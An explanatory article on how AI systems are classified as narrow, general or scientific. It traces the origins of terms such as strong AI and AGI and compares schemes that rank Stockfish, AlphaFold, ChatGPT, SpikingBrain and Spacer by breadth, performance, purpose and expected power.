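# Narrow, general and scientific AI: how AI systems are classified by capability and why the categories blur

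## What narrow, general and scientific AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for computer systems that do things people associate with intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or working out the shape of a molecule. These systems have less in common than the name suggests. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists protein predictors, chess programs, transcription software, recommendation systems and face matchers among the "diverse and unrelated technologies" called AI. People therefore sort AI systems into kinds, mostly using the labels narrow, general and scientific.

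An AI system is narrow if it is built for one task or a small set of clearly defined tasks, no matter how well it performs them. The best chess programs are narrow even though they beat every human player.

"General" has two meanings in AI. The weaker one applies to general-purpose models. A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values, and most current AI systems contain one. Developers set those values through training, in which they run the function on examples and adjust the values until its outputs fit. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each, such as summarising a contract, finding a bug in a program and planning a week of meals. It need not match a person at any of them. The stronger and much more contested meaning is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches human ability across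 most cognitive tasks.

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, was general-purpose in 2023 but was not AGI in the sense most people give the word. In September 2023, a Google DeepMind group, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, put ChatGPT in the "general" column of a grid of breadth and performance because it could attempt a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also wrote that no public system had yet reached "Competent AGI", which they defined as performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT reached that level in short essays and simple code, but not in mathematics or factual accuracy. The group called ChatGPT's cell in the grid "Emerging AGI", which has probably added to the confusion. Models have improved a great deal since then, and there are now many more ways to measure them. On one measure that Fortune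 (2026) describes, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025.

Scientific AI is the loosest of the three labels. It covers AI used to produce scientific knowledge, but people may use it to refer to a system's purpose, its design or its autonomy. A chatbot that helps a chemist analyse results is scientific only in purpose. A model trained only on chemical data is scientific in design. A system that chooses its own hypotheses, tests them and writes up the results is scientific in its autonomy, and it may well contain a general-purpose model.

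### Where the words came from

The oldest of these terms, weak and strong AI, originally described two views about computers and minds rather than the breadth of a system's abilities. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) defined weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI as the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things.

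Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. It could answer, for example, whether a customer who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying had eaten it, even though the story didn't say. The program handled a very narrow range of subjects, but people still made the strong-AI claim for it because that claim was about understanding, not breadth.

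Searle replied with the Chinese room thought experiment. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with rules, written in English, for matching one set of Chinese symbols to another. With good enough rules, the person can produce answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument works. Searle meant it to apply to any program, regardless of how many tasks the program can do.

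The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Gubrud added that such systems would not have to be conscious. His interest was nearly the reverse of Searle's, since he cared about whether the systems could replace people at running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

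Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. The term spread through a second, independent coinage, which the AI researcher Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broad, human-level AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. The book, published as *Artificial General Intelligence*, has a 2007 copyright date.

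"Narrow AI" spread as the opposite of AGI. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong" with "narrow" AI, and Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books. Goertzel did not want to use "strong AI", partly because Searle had already given it a meaning and partly because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed a needlessly insulting label for systems like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion.

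The term "artificial general intelligence" was also partly a criticism of existing research. In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel described the vast bulk of AI research as narrow, and argued that solving small problems in isolation contributes less to general intelligence than researchers assumed. Their examples of narrow AI were chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving. Many people would now classify theorem-proving as scientific AI.

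### Three systems, and how they work

Stockfish is a free chess engine that takes a chess position and returns a recommended move and a score for how good the position is. A search procedure, which programmers wrote by hand, works through possible moves and replies. An evaluation assigns a value to each position the search reaches, and the engine plays the move that leads to the best value it can force.

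Until 2020, experts also wrote the evaluation by hand, using formulas for chess concepts that they tuned by testing. That August the developers added a small neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) as an alternative. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they had trained it on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. In a 60,000-game test, the version with the network won 24,193 games against the older one, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. The team removed the hand-made evaluation in version 16.1. By version 19 the training data had grown to hundreds of billions of positions, which the developers scored with a network from Leela, another chess engine. Within a few years a learned model had replaced the hand-written chess knowledge at the core of the program, but the program still only played chess.

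AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a specialist scientific model, meaning one trained on the data of a single scientific field to make that field's predictions. Such a model learns to predict something that is hard to measure from something that is easy to obtain. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, which is easy to read.

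AlphaFold takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms, which hold clues about which parts of the chain end up next to each other. It predicts a position for each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind trained the 2021 version mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. Later versions also take in other molecules, such as DNA. AlphaFold cannot accept questions about anything outside this field.

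ChatGPT runs on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text. Given some text, an LLM outputs a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build up an answer. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT on very large amounts of text from the web and other sources, then trained them further to follow instructions and reason through problems, partly using human ratings. OpenAI has not published a full account of the data for its recent models.

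ChatGPT accepts text, images or files and produces text, code or pictures. Its abilities to translate and write poetry come from the same training, not from separate routines written by programmers. It can also play chess, though its models play far below Stockfish's level.

### Model, system and product

ChatGPT is a product, and the model is the trained network underneath it. OpenAI has replaced that model many times while keeping the product's name, so a 2023 assessment of ChatGPT concerns a different model from the one people use today. Chatbots in general are products that give access to a language model through conversation. Companies also sell access to the same models in other forms, such as inside programming tools.

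An AI system is the level between the model and the product, and consists of the model and everything its developers have connected to it. According to Burnell and colleagues, this usually includes standing instructions, tools, the ability to act on an environment, and sometimes calls to other AI systems. They recommend testing the whole system because that is what people use, and because outsiders often cannot see how the parts fit together.

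They also concede that, on this approach, the intelligence a tester attributes to a model depends on the equipment around it, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. For example, if a language model runs the chess engine Stockfish as a tool, the system plays at Stockfish's strength, though the model has learned nothing about chess. The result can accurately be described as either a general system that is superhuman at chess or a general system with a narrow one attached. Which description is more useful depends on whether one wants to know what the system will do or what the model has learned.

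An agent is a system that runs a model in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command to run code. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next action. This repeats until the model finishes or someone stops it. The same model can answer a single question in a chatbot and work for hours in an agent, which is one reason it is hard to say how autonomous a model is.

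### Five ways to sort the same systems

AI systems can be classified by breadth (how many kinds of task they can do), performance (how well they do them, usually compared with skilled people), purpose (what people use them for), autonomy (how much they do without human direction or checking) or technology (how they work inside). Each criterion groups the three examples differently.

| Sorted by | Stockfish | AlphaFold | ChatGPT |
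|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One game | One family of predictions | Very many tasks |
| Performance | Above any human | Above any human | Varies widely with the task and the model |
| Purpose | Playing and analysing chess | Biological research | Almost anything, research included |
| Autonomy | Chooses moves unaided, within a game that someone else sets up | Answers one query; people choose the protein and use the result | From one reply to long runs as an agent |
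| Technology | Hand-written search with a small neural network | Neural network trained on protein data | Language models with tools |

The performance entries for Stockfish and AlphaFold follow Morris and colleagues, who put both in their top class of narrow systems. Technology is a particularly poor guide to the other four, since all three systems now contain neural networks. Bender distinguishes a general-purpose type of algorithm, which works on many kinds of training data, from the individual systems trained with it, which remain specialised.

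Most disagreements about where a system belongs come from mixing these five. TechTarget's *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?*, a trade-press definition, uses "narrow" and "weak" as synonyms to describe breadth, although Searle used "weak" in a claim about minds. It classes all modern AI as narrow, including chatbots, because it contrasts narrow AI only with a theoretical system that could take on any task. Morris and colleagues class ChatGPT as general because they ask for a wide range of tasks and grade performance separately. The two may still agree on everything ChatGPT can do. Similarly, people who agree on every fact about AlphaFold and ChatGPT may rank AlphaFold higher or lower depending on whether they compare performance or breadth.

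## The three-tier view that puts scientific AI above chatbots

Sundeep Waslekar, president of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, treats narrow, general and scientific AI as levels on a single spectrum. In Founding Fuel's *What Appears to Be AI Is Not*, he places narrow AI at the low end, chatbots in the middle and scientific AI at the high end. His summary table also has a fourth row, for technologies that are mostly still in development.

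| Type and level | Examples | Purpose | Data and energy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI (low) | FarmBeats, diagnostic AI | Farming, healthcare, logistics | Low to moderate |
| General AI (middle) | ChatGPT, Grok | Writing text, conversation | High |
| Scientific AI (high) | AlphaFold, Spacer, SpikingBrain 1.0 | Discovery in science and mathematics | Moderate to high, but improving quickly |
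| Future AI (no level given) | Qubits, neuromorphic chips | Scientific simulation, sustainable energy | Very little data, very efficient computing |

Waslekar uses "general AI" to mean chatbots, not AGI. FarmBeats is a Microsoft project that collects and analyses data from farms. Grok is the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Qubits are the basic units of quantum computers, and neuromorphic chips imitate how nerve cells fire. The last row's label also includes neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

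### The case for putting discovery first

Waslekar wrote the essay after attending business conferences in Dubai and São Paulo, where executives talked about AI almost entirely in terms of ChatGPT and its competitors. He thinks they overlooked both ends of the spectrum and likens them to people who mistake the screen for the computer.

His main example from the low end is Baramati, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where farmers get early warnings about weather, pests and soil conditions on their phones. He reports productivity gains of up to 40% for crops such as sugarcane. In another version of the essay, *What appears, it is not* in The Jordan Times, he attributes the 40% estimate to the head of the project, who has a stake in its success. Even a much smaller gain would matter a lot to a farmer, but tools like this get little attention in public debates about AI.

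Scientific AI ranks highest in this view because one discovery can matter more than a very large number of conversations. A chatbot that improves an email saves one person a few minutes, while a model that helps chemists find a better battery material can, for decades, benefit everyone who uses batteries.

AI has already contributed to science at a high level. Manyika's *Introductory Notes* (2026) points out that David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design and for predicting protein structures, which is what AlphaFold does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the European weather centre has put AI models into operational use. Some people expect far more. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will compress 50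 to 100 years of biological and medical research into 5 to 10.

Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and MIT FutureTech is "cautiously ambivalent" about such forecasts. Stanford HAI reported that the best agents of the time scored below 20% on tasks that required replicating whole research papers. But Waslekar's argument doesn't depend on the most optimistic forecasts. He also worries that scientific AI could produce dangerous biological agents or break into the systems that control nuclear weapons. Even a modest chance of either the benefits or the disasters would justify more attention than business conferences seem to give them.

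### Four criteria that do not rise together

Waslekar never states what makes one level higher than another. His table and text suggest at least four criteria: what people use a system for, how many domains it covers, how powerful he expects it to be, and how much data and energy it needs. For the levels to form one scale, these criteria would have to increase together, or one would have to take priority.

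Data and energy needs don't increase with each level. Waslekar lists them as highest for chatbots, somewhat lower for scientific AI and lowest at the two extremes. Ranking the levels by efficiency wouldn't produce the same order either, because it would put the farm tools above ChatGPT.

The number of domains is also highest in the middle tier. Waslekar calls the farm and diagnostic tools "single-domain", but AlphaFold is too. Developers train AlphaFold and a model that detects tumours in medical scans each on data from a single field, and both return one kind of prediction. They differ mainly in purpose, since biologists use one and doctors use the other. Purposes have no natural order, and diagnosing a patient is not a lower activity than studying a protein.

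The remaining way to rank the levels is by expected power. In the Founding Fuel essay, Waslekar predicts that scientific and quantum models will be far more powerful than today's agents. This could in principle put the levels in order, but he doesn't say which tasks he has in mind, and his prediction is about future systems, while his examples of scientific AI already exist. The Jordan Times version claims that DeepMind's models and Spacer are already more sophisticated scientifically than anything from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Baidu or Alibaba. That claim is easier to check, because the developers of Spacer and SpikingBrain have published detailed accounts of how they built them.

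### SpikingBrain is a pair of language models

SpikingBrain 1.0 consists of two language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with about 7 billion and 76 billion parameters (adjustable values). In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) mainly aimed to build language models that run efficiently on very long inputs and to show that they could train such models on chips from MetaX instead of Nvidia.

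Long inputs take a lot of computation and memory because of a mechanism called attention. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model must also store a record of every earlier token while it generates text.

Pan and colleagues changed this mechanism in an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch:

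1. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that had already learned from 18 trillion tokens, and reused its parameters wherever they could.
2. They replaced the attention. In the 7B model, half of the attention layers look back over only the latest 4,000 or so tokens. The other half use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a full record. In its basic form the rule is S(new) = S(old) + kᵀv, where k and v are rows of numbers that represent the current token, and kᵀv is the table of all their products. The model reads from S without going back over the text, so each new token costs the same no matter how long the text is.
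3. To make the 76B model, they also copied parts of the network into 16 "experts". Each token passes through one of these and a shared expert, so only about 12 billion parameters are active at a time. This model keeps full attention in four of its layers.
4. They trained the converted models on about 150 billion more tokens, in passages that grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Then they fine-tuned them on examples of general knowledge, dialogue and step-by-step reasoning.
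5. They turned many of the numbers that pass through the network into whole numbers of "spikes", in loose imitation of nerve cells. The spike count is the original number divided by a threshold and rounded. The threshold rises and falls with the average size of the numbers, which keeps most counts small. A neuromorphic chip would do no work where the count is zero.

The 7B model recovered nearly 90% of Qwen's performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 65.8 against Qwen's 74.2. With an input of a million tokens, it began its answer 26.5 times faster than Qwen. Pan and colleagues also report a speed-up of more than 100 times at four million tokens, but they extrapolated Qwen's time because they couldn't run Qwen at that length.

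The energy savings are less certain. Pan and colleagues calculated that an average operation would need 1.13 spikes at about 0.03 picojoules each, compared with 1.5 picojoules for a standard 16-bit operation, a saving of 97.7%. Against 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less energy than 16-bit, they estimated a saving of 85.2%. Both estimates assume idealised hardware. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the successor model, a simulated chip used 46.5% to 48.1% less power than an 8-bit design. The two papers don't measure quite the same thing, but the simulation is probably the better guide to a real chip.

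The tests measure general knowledge, common sense and the understanding of long texts, as tests of ordinary language models do, and none of this is scientific discovery. SpikingBrain is scientific only in the sense that a research institute made it and borrowed some of its design from neuroscience. Waslekar also writes that people cannot interact with scientific models as they do with ChatGPT, but Pan and colleagues fine-tuned SpikingBrain for dialogue. SpikingBrain fits his middle row better than his top one. It could even go in the last row, since the energy savings depend on neuromorphic chips.

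Waslekar's hope that SpikingBrain will need only a fraction of the data behind today's language models is also only partly justified. Its 150 billion tokens were added to the 18 trillion that Qwen had already learned from, an increase of less than 1%. Conversion saves a lot of data for someone who already has a good model, but someone starting from nothing would still need the 18 trillion tokens. SpikingBrain2.0's text model needed only 14 billion extra tokens, but it too was converted from an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

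### Spacer relies on language models to write its ideas

Spacer is a system in which a hand-designed search procedure passes keywords to several language models, though Waslekar calls it a foundation model, meaning a large model that others can adapt to many uses. Lee, Hwang and colleagues built it to produce original research ideas in biology (*Spacer*, 2025). They think language models stay too close to what is common in their training data. For example, when asked for new research ideas, the models often bring up the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, because so many papers in the data present it as novel. Spacer therefore breaks the literature down into single keywords and searches for promising combinations before using any language model.

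The component that does this, Nuri, uses no machine learning. It builds a graph from 180,000 biology papers. Each keyword is a point, and a line joins any two keywords that appear in the same paper. Each paper adds log₂(F + 1) / (n − 1) to the weight of the line between each pair of its keywords. Here n is the number of keywords in the paper, and F is its citation count divided by the average for its field and year. A paper with five keywords and three times the average citations would add log₂(4) / 4, or 0.5, to each of its ten pairs. Nuri then scores sets of keywords from 0 to 1 for likely impact and searches for sets that score well.

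Language models do nearly everything after that. Weaver, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on research papers, turns a keyword set into a one-sentence concept. Sketcher, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, generates a research goal, and another model combines the two into a paragraph. Spacer then draws objections from published papers and revises the paragraph to answer them. It breaks the revised paragraph into a graph of claims and evidence, which it checks against known facts. Finally, one model criticises the idea freely, and a second decides whether any criticism is serious enough to reject it.

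One idea from this process was to add controlled noise to the calcium signals in liver cancer cells to try to restore their normal rhythm. An idea costs less than $3 to produce, mostly for running the language models.

Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately. They gave Nuri 200 papers with at least 15 times the average citations and 200 with fewer than average. Nuri scored 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing. This means that if one picks a paper at random from each group, Nuri rates the highly cited one higher about 74% of the time, so its ratings are useful but noisy.

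Weaver was given keywords from 158 recent articles in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals and asked to reconstruct the research idea behind each. OpenAI's model o3 judged that 135 of the reconstructions matched overall. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scientists who wrote the articles had already worked out which concepts belonged together.

The match can also be loose. In one article, researchers engineered immune cells to release anti-cancer proteins only inside tumours. They inserted the genes for these proteins at the sites of two genes, NR4A2 and RGS16, that are active mainly there. Weaver's version knocks those two genes out, which is a different experiment. Lee and colleagues include this pair among examples they describe as precise recoveries.

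Lee and colleagues also found that Spacer's ideas were closer in meaning to those in published papers than ideas from five leading language models were. But an idea can resemble a good paper and still be wrong. They didn't test any of Spacer's new ideas in a laboratory, and they name automated experiments as their next step.

Spacer's design gives Waslekar some support. Lee and colleagues doubt that language models alone can produce truly original science, and they attribute all of Spacer's creativity to Nuri. They anticipate the objection that combining the keywords also takes creativity, and answer that the inspiration lies in choosing the words. That seems to overstate Nuri's role, because a set that includes "opsin", "viral vector" and "brain stimulation" isn't a hypothesis until Weaver proposes how the items connect.

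Even if Spacer's results are mostly due to Nuri, the system can't produce a research idea without the kind of model that Waslekar puts a level below it. Spacer uses OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1, which come from three of the five companies that he ranks below it. His claim could still be true, since a system can do things that none of its parts can. But this dependence makes the two levels hard to separate, and Lee and colleagues expect better language models to improve Spacer too. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that Waslekar counts as scientific, also gets its proposals from language models.

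Waslekar also contrasts Spacer's $3.5 million in seed funding with the $500 billion for Stargate, the American data-centre project. The comparison leaves out what OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and the others spent on the models that Spacer uses.

### Ranking by stakes

A defender of Waslekar could accept all of this and reply that he ranks AI systems by how much is at stake rather than by how they are designed. His writing supports this reading, since he describes a contest among nations, companies and scientists and says that whoever controls scientific AI will control humanity's future.

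Waslekar's later column *Revolution Inside AI* places language models at the lower end of an "AI value chain" and control over scientific discovery and advanced models at the upper end. He expects a few countries, such as the United States, China and South Korea, to hold the upper end. He fears that India and several Middle Eastern countries will supply data, labour and energy while depending on others for the technology that matters most. If this is the point of the ranking, AlphaFold and Spacer belong together because of what discoveries could do for whoever makes them, even though AlphaFold is a protein predictor and Spacer is mostly a chain of language models.

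This is a coherent way to rank AI, and a foreign ministry may find it more useful than a ranking by design. However, it ranks uses more than it ranks systems. Grok 4 would belong in the middle when it drafts an email and at the top when it works inside Spacer. Ranking by results so far would also change the order. If the figure from Baramati is even roughly right, the farm warnings have done more good than Spacer had when Lee and colleagues described it. Waslekar's order must therefore rest on expected consequences, about which reasonable people disagree widely.

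Ranking AI systems by consequence also doesn't rank them by capability. A system at the top of a capability scale should be able to do what the systems below it do, or at least do comparable things better. AlphaFold may well matter more than ChatGPT, but it can't summarise a letter or answer a question in English.

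## The view that breadth and performance are separate scales

Morris and colleagues graded breadth and performance separately in a scheme known as "Levels of AGI", so they did not have to rank AlphaFold against ChatGPT.

They started from nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It needn't be conscious or think as people do.
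2. Measure both breadth and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. Cognitive tasks include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Count what a system could do, even if legal or social obstacles keep anyone from using it that way.
5. Test systems on realistic tasks that people value, even if artificial tests are easier to score.
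6. Describe stages along the way instead of a single finish line, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

The last principle lets rival definitions of AGI coexist. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match this definition to level 4 of their scheme, but they think level 2 best fits most other definitions. On this view, two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have different levels in mind.

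### The grid

The scheme is a grid with six levels of performance and two columns for breadth. "Narrow" has its usual meaning, while a general system must do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. From level 2 up, Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group.

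The placements below date from September 2023. Those in the general column are now history, because developers have since replaced every model in it.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
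| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be "artificial superintelligence") |

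A general system's overall level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform well above that level on some tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore listed the language models of 2023 a second time, at level 2 in the narrow column, for the few tasks they did well.

Some of the placements are odd. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, so on performance alone it would belong at level 5, but Morris and colleagues put it at level 0 because they don't count it as AI. The lowest level therefore sorts systems by technology, which is hard to reconcile with their first principle. Deep Blue is below Stockfish even though it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This is probably because Kasparov won one game of that match, while no human can now compete with Stockfish.

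DALL-E 2 is a more serious problem for the grid. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because it made better images than most people can draw, but the grid is supposed to compare systems with people who draw well. Against professional illustrators, DALL-E 2 might have ranked much lower. Morris and colleagues also noted that many users found it hard to write good prompts, so in practice it might have been only Competent. They called all the placements approximate, and these examples suggest that a system can move a level or two depending on whom it is compared with.

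### Breadth depends on the threshold

Breadth and performance aren't fully independent in this scheme, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. One therefore has to choose the target before counting the tasks.

Suppose that two invented systems take the same 100 tasks. System A is at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 10 tasks and at the 20th on the other 90. System B is at the 55th percentile on 80 tasks and at the 30th on the other 20. The number of tasks each one covers depends on where the threshold is:

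| Threshold | Tasks System A covers | Tasks System B covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 100 | 100 |
| 25th percentile | 10 | 100 |
| 50th percentile | 10 | 80 |
| 90th percentile | 10 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0 |

System B covers eight times as many tasks as system A when the performance threshold is the 50th percentile, but it covers none at the 90th, where A still covers its 10. Which system is more general therefore depends on the threshold.

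The right threshold depends on what the user needs. A small business that wants passable help with everything from invoices to translation should prefer B, while a hospital that needs an expert second opinion on one of A's 10 tasks should prefer A. B's higher average percentile (50, compared with 27.5 for A) doesn't help someone who needs expert work.

One system is strictly broader than another only if it covers at least as many tasks at every performance threshold and more at some. The best models of late 2026 are probably broader than the ChatGPT of 2023 in this sense. Neither Stockfish nor the ChatGPT of 2023 is strictly broader than the other, because ChatGPT covered far more tasks at a low threshold, while Stockfish covers one task at the highest.

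The grid also needs a second cut-off, for the share of tasks a system must pass. B reaches the Competent threshold on 80% of tasks, so it is Competent AGI if the required share is 75% but only Emerging if it is 90%. Morris and colleagues declined to set a figure. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also perform unevenly across tasks and still count as generally intelligent.

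### More than two degrees of breadth

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property", and they are interested in how this affects regulation. A specialised agent may cause serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to affect many sectors at once, while a general one could spread problems from one sector to another. A regulator would therefore want to know how general an agent is, not just whether it is general.

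They propose five levels of generality, above a level 0 for systems that can't do any task:

1. **Single speciality.** The agent masters one task and can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones. AlphaGo, which only plays Go, is their example.
2. **Task domain mastery.** It masters a set of closely related tasks. They put Waymo's self-driving car here, because driving combines several tasks, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules.
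3. **Multiple task domain mastery.** It works across domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, are both here.
4. **Majority task domain mastery.** It works across most domains of human cognitive work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place no system here. An invented example would be an assistant that could do most desk jobs, from auditing to counselling, but still failed at a few.
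5. **Fully general.** It can do every cognitive task that humans can. This level is also empty, and an example would be the same assistant with no failures left.

The extra levels separate systems that the grid groups together. Morris and colleagues expected fully self-driving cars to be narrow AI at level 4 or 5, in the same column as AlphaGo. But a car that can cope with roadworks, cyclists and a passenger who changes the destination has a much wider range than AlphaGo, which only plays Go.

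The objection is only partly fair. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, breadth is a quantity, such as the 80 tasks that System B covers. They lose that number when they sort systems into two columns, but anyone with the task scores could report it instead.

Unlike the grid, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels don't specify how well an agent must do a task to have mastered it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit ChatGPT-3.5 with mastery of several domains, while Morris and colleagues thought the chatbots of 2023 were at about the level of an unskilled person on most tasks. If mastery means the 50th percentile, System B might reach level 4, but if it means the 90th, B hasn't mastered anything. Level 3 is also very wide, ranging from a 2022 chatbot to a system just short of covering most human cognitive work. The two schemes would work better together, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's degrees of breadth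 and a stated percentile for each.

Even specialists can confuse the two scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call levels 2 to 5 of the grid higher levels of "generality", although they are levels of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, credits Morris and colleagues with five gradations of generality, then repeats the complaint that they have only two.

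### Four labels for the same two systems

The labels given to AlphaFold and ChatGPT vary between schemes. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, an explainer for the general public, classes all existing AI as narrow, as does TechTarget. IBM includes ChatGPT on the grounds that it is limited to "the single task of text-based chat".

In *The myth of the monolith*, written for the Brookings Institution, Kerry and Mishra (2025) distinguish systems built for a defined set of tasks from those trained on broad data to produce flexible outputs. They call AlphaFold narrow and large language models "general-purpose or generative". Waslekar puts AlphaFold in a higher tier than chatbots because it helps with scientific discovery.

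| Scheme | AlphaFold | ChatGPT | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Narrow (implied, since all existing AI is) | Narrow | Whether a system can learn any intellectual task a human can |
| Kerry and Mishra | Narrow | General-purpose or generative | What developers built and trained it for |
| Waslekar, in Founding Fuel | Scientific, high level | General, middle level | Purpose and expected power |
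| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman narrow | Emerging AGI (in 2023) | Breadth and performance |

Three of the four schemes make AlphaFold narrow. Waslekar is the exception, because he ranks by something other than breadth.

IBM's reason for calling ChatGPT narrow, that text-based chat is a single task, is weaker. Chat is how people reach the model, and within a chat they can ask for a translation, a proof or a working program. If text-based chat counts as one task, so could office work, and then a system that did every office job would be narrow too. The label can still be a reasonable way to say that ChatGPT isn't AGI, but IBM's readers might conclude that ChatGPT is about as limited as Siri, which is on the same list of narrow systems.

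Kerry and Mishra's distinction is more useful for policy. They argue that a system that predicts how proteins fold poses different risks from one that generates text, and needs different tests. Governments that equate AI with language models may neglect specialised systems in fields like vision and robotics. However, their two categories don't measure performance, so a weak chatbot and the best model of 2026 would get the same label. The grid separates them more clearly, at least in principle.

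### Where the strongest models of late 2026 belong

By late 2026 the strongest models were doing things that almost no skilled adult could do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow under an outside force, can break down in finite time. Another is the translation of a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. On tasks like these, the models would be at level 4 or 5 of the grid.

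Genewein and colleagues nonetheless write that current models are "not yet general enough" to be AGI, which they equate with level 2, Competent AGI. Two of the grid's original designers, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, are among the co-authors. Their view would leave the best models at level 1, in the same cell as the ChatGPT of 2023. This placement follows from the rule that a general system's level is its minimum over most tasks. A model can go from schoolbook algebra to research mathematics without moving up a level if it still falls short on enough other tasks.

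It is hard to say whether the models still fall short on that many tasks, partly because nobody has agreed on a list of tasks. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses several candidates, including psychological frameworks with 10 to 20 broad abilities, an American database of 232 work activities and a European one of about 14,000 skills. Kerry and Mishra drew on a collection of more than 20,000 tasks that AI researchers use as tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, but choosing the abilities and their weights also takes judgement.

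The result can depend on how finely a list divides the work. If someone split each of System B's 20 weak tasks into four smaller ones and left the rest alone, the list would have 160 tasks, and B's share at the 50th percentile would drop from 80% to 50%, though its abilities hadn't changed. The same would happen to a real model if a list had many entries for, say, reading people's moods and only one for programming.

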